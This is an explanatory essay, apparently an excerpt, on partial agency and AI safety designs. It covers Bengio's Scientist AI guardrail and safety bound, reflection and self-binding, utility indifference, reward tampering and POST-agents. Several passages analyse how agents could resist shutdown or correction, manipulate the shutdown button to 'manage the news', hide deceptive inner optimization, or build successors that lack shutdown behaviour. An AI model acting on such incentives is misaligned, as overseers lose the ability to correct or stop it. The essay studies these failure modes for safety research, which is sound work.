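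Q(A wins | the forecast gives A 90%) = Q(B wins | the forecast gives B 90%)

If the question doesn't mention a forecast, the predictor must give both candidates the same chance. It can therefore recognize that its forecasts sway voters, but it can't favor A in order to get the extra computers A would buy it.

The definition also rules out some forms of steering over many steps. In an example from the paper, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for the probability of a move to the right comes true. The mirror-image reshuffling requires the forecasts at 3 and −3 to add up to 1. A predictor that steered the marker toward 5 would fail because it would forecast 3/4 at both points. One that steered toward 0 would pass because it would forecast 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3. The definition can't rule out steering toward a target that the reshuffling leaves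 in place.

It also doesn't apply to outcomes that the past already determines, and it constrains the predictor less when outcomes aren't equally likely. If the evidence gives A a 60% chance of winning, swapping the winners would change the probabilities, so this reshuffling isn't allowed. Other reshufflings are still allowed, such as those among equally likely ways for A to win, but they constrain the predictor only if it can answer questions about those ways. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. The outcomes people worry about, such as whether a company gives an AI system more power, rarely come in equally likely pairs.

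Consequence-invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that always answers 1/2 satisfies it. The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior satisfies it too, because a reshuffling changes neither the prior nor the data. A partly trained predictor almost certainly doesn't, because its errors will be lopsided. The paper therefore requires only that training treat a predictor and its reshuffled version alike:

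ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1))

where ν is the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards particular outcomes would break this symmetry. They haven't shown that removing all such rewards is enough to ensure it, or that the stop-gradient design does.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

The predictor says what would follow from each possible forecast, but something still has to decide which forecast to publish. Separate code, called the scaffold, looks for a forecast q that would come true:

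q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

In the startup example, only 0.6 qualifies. If no forecast qualifies, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. If several qualify, it must choose by explicit rules that people can audit.

The choice of rule can greatly affect the outcome. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast nearest 0.5, the scaffold would publish 0.6, making a bank run six times as likely as under the lowest-harm rule.

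So the design moves the choice from the predictor to the scaffold. This improves on ordinary retraining, which leaves the choice to chance, because people can read the scaffold's rule, object to it and change it. But a rule that minimizes harm selects forecasts by their effects, so the system as a whole is no longer indifferent to them.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which Bengio described to 80,000 Hours as "a kind of agentic thing". Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount. On this scale, an increase from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. The paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be false if the answer is a warning someone needs.

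Both parts of the scaffold rely on the predictor's conditional answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these accurate is still an open problem. The system publishes at most one forecast for each event, so nobody sees what other forecasts would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the training data include small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes in known ways.

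### The safety bound

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event. A predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing an answer. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

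To define the two factors, we sort randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. For example, if R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

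Whatever band the predictor is in, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad · R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either one in practice.

The reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues stress that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

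However, this argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. Neural networks tend to give similar answers to similar questions, so a single mistaken generalization, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce thousands of the errors at once. If 1% of predictors made that generalization, 1% would be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the errors are correlated.

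The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal favors dangerous predictors. In a 2025 talk, Bengio used Go to show how rare success is without such a signal. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10^(−200). Trained programs win regularly because training rewards winning. Scientist AI training would not reward harm, but it would still favor accuracy and coherence, so dangerous predictors could become more common if they happen to share features that improve either one.

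Researchers could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but experiments couldn't show that the value is high enough. A randomly initialized network almost never predicts well, so researchers can't simply sample the bands that contain good predictors.

The theorem also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. This could be false, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, 500 answers would multiply the odds of harm by about 150. If the assumption holds, a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe whatever the values of C_bad and R_shell. The theorem is for predictors that don't yet match it exactly, which in practice means all predictors.

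LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper says that it does not cover:

- people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- dangers that the posterior itself fails to recognize
- a prior or dataset that someone designed to produce harmful predictions
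- questions written to trick the system
- several predictors that interact
- agents built on top of the predictor

The paper also doesn't provide a finished method for rewriting the training data.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that training could produce an inner optimizer even if nothing rewards having goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would need to make many coordinated errors to cause harm, and that training penalizes those errors. The system also has a component that proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, and the predictor must estimate the probability of each one. A plan to deceive people might show up in these steps, but Bengio and colleagues admit that a network could have beliefs it can't express in words. Bengio said in the 2025 talk that the meaning of the statements might also drift, and that this part could prove hard.

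This reply works best against an inner optimizer that makes many errors during training. One that errs only on a few rare, important questions would lose little, so the argument against it depends on C_bad and R_shell being small.

Critics also doubt that the design can compete. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the 2025 proposal, argues that a system that can't explore will fall behind systems that can. It adds that a system can't learn what causes what from data unless it also acts or makes causal assumptions. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects.

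Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of other agents' actions, and that a separate agent could use its predictions to choose experiments. He expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because it uses the same kinds of networks and raw data, and expects better reasoning to make the predictor more capable. LawZero plans to test these forecasts on small models. It also plans to adapt existing models, which is much cheaper than training from scratch, but Bengio said the mathematical guarantees would not apply to the adapted models.

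Later training runs raise another problem because their data will include events that earlier predictions influenced. Bengio and colleagues reply that each run uses a fixed dataset, so training doesn't reward the current predictor for shaping the data its successors will see. If the records include the published forecasts, a later predictor can also learn how events respond to them. But even if each training run followed the rules, a company might keep whichever series of predictors gave the best results in use. That selection would be an outer loop like the one that revealed hidden incentives in the experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

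A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the best one. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that even an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. LawZero intends to build agents from the predictor, and Bengio replies that they can be safe too. An agent trained separately might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, so Bengio would use one network for both agent and guardrail and avoid optimizing the agent's choices where the guardrail is unsure. He believes that similar mathematics will apply to such agents, but the 2026 paper leaves them to future work. It warns that training the predictor itself on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

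## The argument that reflection turns partial agents into full ones

Even if training produces a partial agent, the agent may not stay one. If it can think about how it makes decisions, it may notice what it is giving up and do something about it. The argument goes like this:

1. The agent values outcomes that its choices affect through channels it ignores.
2. It can see that its decision rule forgoes some of that value.
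3. It can change the rule or bind itself to act differently.
4. So it will, and it will keep going until it ignores no channel.

The price-taking firm in the first worked example earns 4.5 by selling 3 units. It knows the demand curve, so its owner can work out that a policy of selling 2 would earn 6. An owner who wants profit would tell the sales department to follow that policy.

The first premise excludes agents that care only about the channels they use, since they have no motive to change. Even for other agents, step 4 doesn't follow from the premises, because it also assumes that the agent will act on what it sees and that it is possible for it to become a full agent.

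### Where the argument comes from

Omohundro (2009) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same design, whatever its goal. A system that improves its own software performs better from then on, so it has a strong reason to look for improvements. It also has a strong reason to be careful, because accidentally changing its goals would do lasting damage by the standard of its present ones. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely and remove whatever makes them waste resources, such as circular preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles.

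Markets and evolution also select against such patterns, but only when a competitor is exploiting them. A system that inspects itself can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, so reflection could remove a kind of partial agency that training did not remove.

Omohundro thinks designers could do little to stop this. If they gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second system without the aversion, or add a new layer of software and change only that.

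*Partial Agency* describes an "immense pressure toward full agency". Demski had expected this pressure because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to favor the same intermediate steps.

Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that one version of the argument fails. That version, inspired partly by Omohundro, predicts that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Omohundro's own claim applies only when removing the irrationality doesn't take too many resources. A system that will never meet anyone able to exploit its circular preferences has little reason to devote any resources to fixing them.

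*AI prediction case study 5* objects that humans don't maximize expected utility and don't often try to become more rational. Some have deliberately avoided it, such as the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit make people fitter to serve Satan. This is evidence against the claim that step 4 holds for all intelligent agents, but it is weaker evidence about software, because people can't edit their own minds the way a program might edit its code.

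Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those produced by its own improvements, mostly for the same reasons that people do. This could lead an agent to leave its decision rule alone even when it sees that the rule causes a loss. But an agent can bind itself on a single choice without creating a more capable successor, so Salib's argument applies less to self-binding.

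The agent also needs a fixed standard for judging changes. Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and evaluates the future with its current utility function. If an agent's priorities shift over time, the result then depends on when it makes the change.

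### An agent that binds its later self

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter gives a weight of 1 to an immediate reward, 1/2 to a reward one step away and 1/3 to a reward two steps away. At time 1 it will be able to take a reward of 5 or wait until time 2 for a reward of 8.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 5 at time 1 | Value of 8 at time 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 2.5 | 2.67 | Wait for 8 |
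| Time 1 | 5 | 4 | Take 5 |

At time 0 the agent wants to wait, but it foresees that it will take the 5. It would therefore pay up to 0.17 at time 0 for something that removes the choice, such as an account locked until time 2. All three premises hold, and the agent does what the argument predicts.

At time 1 the agent would pay up to 1 to open the account, so reflection then leads it toward the opposite choice. The result depends on whether the lock holds.

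If the agent could at time 0 rewrite all its later decisions, it would make each of them use its time-0 weights. A reward at time i would then have a weight of 1/(1 + i) in every decision, so the agent would be dynamically consistent. It would also become more patient as time passed. At time 10, the original agent values a reward one step away half as much as an immediate one. The rewritten agent gives them weights of 1/12 and 1/11, so it values the later reward about 92% as much.

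The rewritten agent's decisions no longer conflict with each other, but it still doesn't count all rewards equally. It carries out the preferences it had at time 0, when a reward 99 steps away mattered a hundredth as much as an immediate one.

### A causal agent that becomes a one-boxer

Suppose a causal decision theorist will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time, so agents that take one box get $990,000 on average and agents that take both get $11,000. Today someone offers to turn the agent into a one-boxer for $10. Accepting would cause a different prediction, so the agent counts this effect. It expects to gain $979,000 for $10, so it accepts.

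If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, the offer comes too late to affect the prediction. The agent refuses because becoming a one-boxer would cost it the $1,000 in the other box as well as the $10 fee, however likely the opaque box is to be full.

A causal agent that could write its own replacement would therefore write one that takes one box when the prediction depends on the new code, and both boxes when the predictor used only the old code. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this kind of successor (CDT is short for causal decision theory). The successor isn't a full agent, because its winnings depend on when the predictor examined the code, even if the predictions are equally accurate. It averages $11,000 with a predictor that examined the old code a minute before the change, which might have foreseen the change, and $990,000 with one that examined the new code a minute after.

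In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat this as a flaw in causal decision theory because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Causal theorists can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that an agent may benefit from acquiring a disposition to act irrationally.

The desire to bind oneself doesn't depend on how the agent discounts. Demski points out that even an exponential discounter, whose weights are consistent over time, can choose inconsistently, because it can want both boxes in today's Newcomb problem while preferring that its later self take one box in future problems.

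*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case in which a causal agent fails to protect itself from blackmail even when it can modify itself in advance. A blackmailer can release a virus that harms the agent, then demand money to stop it. The blackmailer predicts the agent's response from its original source code and releases the virus only if the agent seems likely to pay. An agent that would refuse is therefore safe. But nothing the agent does now can change what its original code was, so a causal agent sees no benefit in becoming one that refuses, and any successor it would choose to write also pays. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal agents that modify themselves don't converge on a satisfactory way of making decisions, and that evidential agents have similar problems.

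In these cases the agent uses its present decision rule to judge a change to that rule. The hyperbolic discounter gives some weight to later rewards, and the causal agent counts its influence on future predictions, so both see a gain. But an agent doesn't count a gain that comes only through a channel its present rule ignores. For example, if the price-taking firm's owner also held the price at 3 when comparing policies, they would expect a policy of selling 2 to earn 4 and would keep the old policy. The second premise therefore requires the agent both to have a correct model of the world and to count the ignored channel when it chooses its decision rule.

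### Policymakers who take expectations as given

Governments have noticed a problem like this in their own decisions and limited their own later choices. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses inflation as its main example. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, and policymakers then choose the actual rate. If inflation is higher than expected, wages buy less, firms hire more workers, and unemployment falls.

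Let x be actual inflation and y expected inflation, both in percent. Suppose unemployment is 6 − (x − y), and the policymaker would like it to be 4 and inflation to be 0. A quadratic payoff like the one in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) is then

U(x, y) = −½(2 − x + y)² − ½x²

If people understand the policymaker's incentives, they predict inflation correctly, so y = x. A policymaker who takes y as given chooses x so that U_x = 2 + y − 2x = 0. Substituting y = x gives inflation of 2%.

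| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 6% | −2 |
| Policymaker breaks the promise by surprise | 0% | 1% | 5% | −1 |
| People expect what the policymaker will do | 2% | 2% | 6% | −4 |

The policymaker would do best if people believed the promise of low inflation and the policymaker then broke it. Because people foresee this, the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. Kydland and Prescott write that such a policy "ignores the effects" of later policy on earlier decisions. Those effects are the missing second term of the two-channel slope.

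They add that the policymaker considers the whole future, so myopia isn't the cause. By the time the policymaker acts, people have already agreed on wages, just as the predictor has already filled the boxes. A causal theorist could say that the policymaker no longer has any influence to ignore. But the policymaker's general way of choosing does influence expectations, because people can predict it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences contrasts this with Strotz's work on savings, in which people's preferences change over time. Here the policymaker wants the same thing throughout and still benefits from being bound.

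The same problem arises in areas other than inflation. A government may want nobody to build on a flood plain, but once people have built houses there, it will want to protect them. People expect this, so they build. Taxes on capital are an extreme case. After people have saved, a 100% tax on the income from their savings can't discourage that saving, so a government that needs enough revenue will impose one. If people foresee the tax, they save nothing, and the government has to rely on higher taxes on work.

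Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are hard to change. They suggested, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only after two years. But simple rules can prevent a government from responding to unexpected events. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who puts four times as much weight on inflation lowers it from 2% to 0.5% and raises the public's payoff from −4 to about −2.1.

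From the early 1990s, several countries made their central banks more independent. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, as did discussions about the design of the European Central Bank. The Academy says the reforms were arguably an important reason for the low inflation that followed, and cites evidence that they didn't raise average unemployment.

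This history supports the first three premises, since governments saw the loss and found ways to bind themselves. It fits the last step less well, because Rogoff's banker still takes expectations as given when setting inflation. The remedy replaced one partial agent with another whose different priorities offset the error.

Omohundro mentions a similar exception to the principle that AI systems will protect their goals. A system might give itself a desire to retaliate, even when doing so harms it, and reveal this desire to deter others from harming it. When others respond to an agent's decision rule, the best rule may be one that ignores some consequences. An agent that considers every way its rule affects outcomes could therefore choose to act as a partial agent.

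### Whether full agency is possible

The clearest picture of how an agent could come to use every channel is Shah's ideal learner, which replays the whole history of the universe and improves the agent after each run. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Shah stresses that this learner is outside the universe. Nothing inside the universe can predict or interfere with the learning process, and the agent gets as many attempts as it needs. Demski roughly agrees that this is the best way to think of full agency.

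A real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road differently, so every map the mapmaker draws will be wrong. Shah argued that the world could make any learning process inside it fail in a similar way.

Shah nevertheless expected reflection to move partial agents toward full agency. A model that can reason could follow the same argument, and if it is trying to maximize some simple function of the history of the universe, it should then become more of a full agent. Shah's conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which is a strong form of the first premise.

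The ideal is also hard to define for an agent that cares about an endless future because, as *Partial Agency* notes, having no discounting isn't always well defined. Lattimore and Hutter's waiting game, in which the payment grows until the agent collects it, shows why. The exponential discounter with c = 0.9 collected at step 3. It would collect at step 31 with c = 0.999 and at step 316 with c = 0.99999. With c = 1 there is no best step, because waiting one more step always pays slightly more, but waiting forever pays nothing. Shah's learner has no discount factor and treats any preference for earlier rewards as part of the agent's utility function. This avoids the problem only if some plan is best under that utility function.

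Updateless choice raises a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 when she has a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. Alice would therefore commit to hiding her card before the deal, and an updateless agent hides it without needing to commit.

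This works because Alice can list both possible cards in advance. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, real agents have to think of new possibilities as they go, so an earlier self may not know enough to choose for every situation.

Mathematical facts are especially difficult. In the earlier coin example, the predictor paid $10,000 on heads to agents that would pay $100 on tails. Suppose it instead uses a distant digit of pi, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. Before calculating the digit, an agent gives each result a probability of 1/2, so it values a policy of paying at $4,950. Once it finds that the digit is odd, it values the same policy at −$100. A standard Bayesian agent gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so it has no earlier uncertainty to go back to.

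To be fully updateless, an agent would have to choose its policy from a state in which it hadn't yet worked out the digit. But the less it had worked out, the worse it would be at choosing policies for everything else.

### Demski's conjecture

In October 2019, Demski conjectured that no learning system can produce full agency, in the sense of eventually learning to take every Pareto improvement. He reasoned by analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. The hypotheses inside a learning system compete for influence, somewhat like participants in a market, and the training procedure sets the rules. Mechanism design is known for proofs that no set of rules can achieve everything a designer wants, so Demski suspected something similar about learning. He called the conjecture vague because he hadn't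 defined what it would mean to learn to take every improvement.

Demski also gave a reason to doubt it, the argument from reflection. Agents often have an incentive to make themselves more consistent. If agents with many different starting points would all modify themselves toward full agency, training would only need to produce one of those agents. A proof about what training rewards wouldn't rule out such self-modification.

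The hyperbolic discounter and the causal agent only partly support this doubt, because both improve by their own standards but stop before reaching full agency. *Partial Agency* allows for an outcome like this, in which agents achieve some aspects of full agency, such as cooperating with others who reason as they do, but not the rest.

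## Which forms of partial agency survive self-modification

The main reply to the argument from reflection is that an agent uses its current decision rule to decide whether to change that rule. If the agent ignores a channel even when choosing a decision rule, as the firm's owner did by holding the price fixed while comparing policies, it has no reason to become a full agent.

But an agent with no reason to change may have no reason to stay as it is, either. It might give up its partiality for a trivial reward or lose it by accident. It might also stay partial itself but build other agents that aren't. So there are three questions to ask about any design:

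- Does the agent want to remove its partiality?
- Does it want to keep it?
- Will the agents it builds inherit it?

### Myopic agents don't care either way

The absolutely myopic agent always presses the button, gaining 1 now and losing 10 in the next episode. If someone offered it a patch that would make all its later decisions farsighted, it wouldn't pay a cent, because the losses the patch would prevent all fall in later episodes, which have no weight in its present decision. For the same reason, it wouldn't pay a cent to block the patch, and it would install the patch if someone paid it a cent.

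The agent is just as indifferent to what it builds. If writing a helper program would improve its answer to today's question, it will write whichever program improves that answer most. It will accept a helper with long-term plans of its own as long as the helper's first answer is good.

An agent whose objective concerns only its outputs, as Hubinger proposed, is in a similar position, because it ignores the effects of changing itself when it ranks possible outputs. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a myopic agent that imitates a person. If a user asks it to write a new AI agent, it will write the one the person would have written, and the new agent might care a great deal about consequences.

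These designs do escape the argument from reflection, but only while nothing gives them a small immediate reason to change.

### Utility indifference

Other designs make an agent ignore one channel of influence, such as its effect on whether people shut it down. Suppose an agent has an ordinary goal, U_N, and a second goal, U_S, which takes over when someone presses a shutdown button and rewards the agent for shutting down safely. The agent gains by preventing the press if it expects less utility under U_S than under U_N, and by causing the press if it expects more. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction, called utility indifference, that makes the two expected utilities equal.

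Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyze a simple version. The agent takes an action a, someone may press the button, and the agent then acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts what it expects from U_S. The agent's expected utility is therefore E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not the button is pressed. Since this doesn't depend on the probability of a press, the agent won't give up any expected utility to change that probability. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f(a) is a constant and only U_S depends on what it does next.

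However, agents that it builds may not inherit this behavior. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop when someone presses the button lowers U_N by 1 unit, and that machinery that keeps running would be a disaster according to U_S.

| | Machinery stops | Machinery keeps running |
|---|---|---|
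| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the disaster, so the agent saves the 1 unit and lets the machinery run. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the disaster. The agent wouldn't give up utility to build machinery that resists the button, but it passes on its shutdown behavior only when it loses no utility by doing so.

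Soares and colleagues think this problem is hard to fix, because the compensation that causes it also makes the agent indifferent. They say that Armstrong's version avoids the problem, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts the idea to agents whose utility functions change over time. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the related aim of having an agent switch from one reward function to another while acting as if it had not expected the change.

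An agent may also want to remove the button if the designers calculate the compensation at the wrong point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which the compensation equals the utility the agent expects once it has reached the situation where people can shut it down. The agent may then do better by never reaching that situation, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the utility the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

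Even the version in *Corrigibility* gives the agent some reasons to interfere. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it could first build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent also has a reason to change the programmers if they tend to press the button after something the agent considers good news.

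### Judging a change by present or future goals

Everitt and colleagues' 2016 result on self-modification depends on how an agent evaluates a change to its own goals. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

Suppose the program has a discount factor of 0.9 and now earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total discounted value of 5. After the change, it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step, measured by its original goal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the change as follows.

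| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if its play won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, counting the change in its play | 5 | 1 |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves general results about three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent always does best by giving itself an easy goal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that leave its behavior just as good by its original goal.

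The ignorant agent is a partial agent because its action affects the future through both the chessboard and its own later play, but it accounts only for the effects through the chessboard. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could fully understand self-modification and still calculate this way.

Realistic agents keep their goals, so they would also keep partiality that is built into those goals, such as caring only about outputs. The theorem doesn't cover partiality that makes an agent's decisions conflict over time, because it assumes exponential discounting. A hyperbolic discounter that considers how modifying itself would affect its later choices will try to constrain those choices in advance.

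A realistic agent also resists correction. It will oppose its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its original goal. If they intended it to learn its goal gradually from people, it will have an incentive to stop learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that can gather rocks or diamonds. Its initial reward function favors rocks, so it keeps gathering them and avoids both the user and the settings that store its reward function.

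The same paper contrasts this agent with one that ignores changes to its own future goals. It plans as if its later selves will pursue its present goal, even when the user is about to replace that goal. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so the blind spot that let the chess program damage itself now makes an agent easier to correct. However, some of its plans will fail. It might spend all day moving rocks toward a truck but never load them, because by then its goal has changed to diamonds. It also has no reason to protect this blind spot or to build it into other agents.

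### POST-agency

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) aims to keep agents from resisting shutdown by leaving gaps in their preferences. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Lacking a preference means that the agent would choose between them at random.

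In practice, each option gives the agent some chance of every length of life. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, most of which competent agents should satisfy, the agent maximizes

Σ_l u_l(X)

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of option X if the agent's life has length l. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by P(l | X), the chance of that length if it chooses X. A POST-agent leaves this factor out. It may know that it can affect the time of its shutdown, but it acts as if it can't.

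In Thornley's main example, the agent cares only about making paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a long life | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown, but a POST-agent allows it, because it would lose a paperclip by resisting whether its life is short or long. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always means giving something up, so POST-agents will almost never resist, even if their other goals are bad. POST-agents can still make long-term investments, since they treat the chance of shutdown as fixed. Thornley considers this an improvement on Armstrong's agents, which act as if shutdown will never happen and so have no reason to stay responsive to a shutdown command.

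Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a POST-agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes. The person reasons that they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail, so they shouldn't pay. They overlook that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed similar cases and replied that the reasoning fails only because the person prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake.

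But this reply doesn't help users who do care whether the agent keeps working. Thornley gives an example in which an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time, and working legally leads to shutdown 1% of the time, so working brings in $100 on average and stealing brings in $3. The POST-agent still steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether the agent is shut down or keeps running. Thornley accepts this drawback but notes that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft.

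Thorstad objects more broadly that the loss has no limit. Experimenters have trained POST-agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins. These agents choose at random between the short and long versions, and would do so however many coins the long one offered. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting without better evidence that agents would resist a shutdown request when the alternative is a catastrophe.

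A POST-agent might want to fill the gaps in its preferences, because an agent with such gaps can accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, which prevents the loss and leaves the gaps in place.

Another case is harder to dismiss. Suppose a coin toss will decide what the agent can do. If it lands heads, the agent can either accept a 20% chance of a long life worth 6 or resist shutdown, which raises the chance to 80% but lowers the value to 5. A short life is worth 1 either way. If the coin lands tails, the agent will have a long life worth 1. After heads, the agent won't resist, because 6 is more than 5. Before the toss, it compares the average value of a long life under each plan:

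- accept after heads: (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 ≈ 1.83
- resist after heads: (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 ≈ 2.78

Beforehand, the agent wants its later self to resist, because resisting makes more of its possible long lives good. It therefore has a reason to modify its preferences, much as the indifferent agent had a reason to build the arm. Thornley calls this a concern but expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. A POST-agent would also use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. This defense depends on the resources required and on human supervision, since the agent's preferences sometimes favor the change.

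In most other situations, a POST-agent has some reason to stay as it is, because a successor that resisted shutdown would waste resources on resisting. Thornley also expects most agents it builds to be POST-agents, since the easiest way to make a capable helper is to copy itself. To make a capable helper without the property, it would probably have to train one, and would then have its own problem of getting that helper to do what it wants. This argument is weaker for helpers that aren't copies, such as the software for the building machinery. A POST-agent might also build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button just because the site is convenient, so Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down.

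### When an agent's decisions cooperate

Partiality can also fail in an agent that never modifies itself. An absolutely myopic agent would leave the button alone if it could coordinate its decisions across episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that this coordination may not require communication. The agent knows that it reasons in much the same way in every episode, so if it decides to press, it can infer that it probably pressed last time too.

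Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that its previous choice was the same as its present one. An evidential decision theorist would value the options at

- pressing: 1 − 10r
- not pressing: −10(1 − r)

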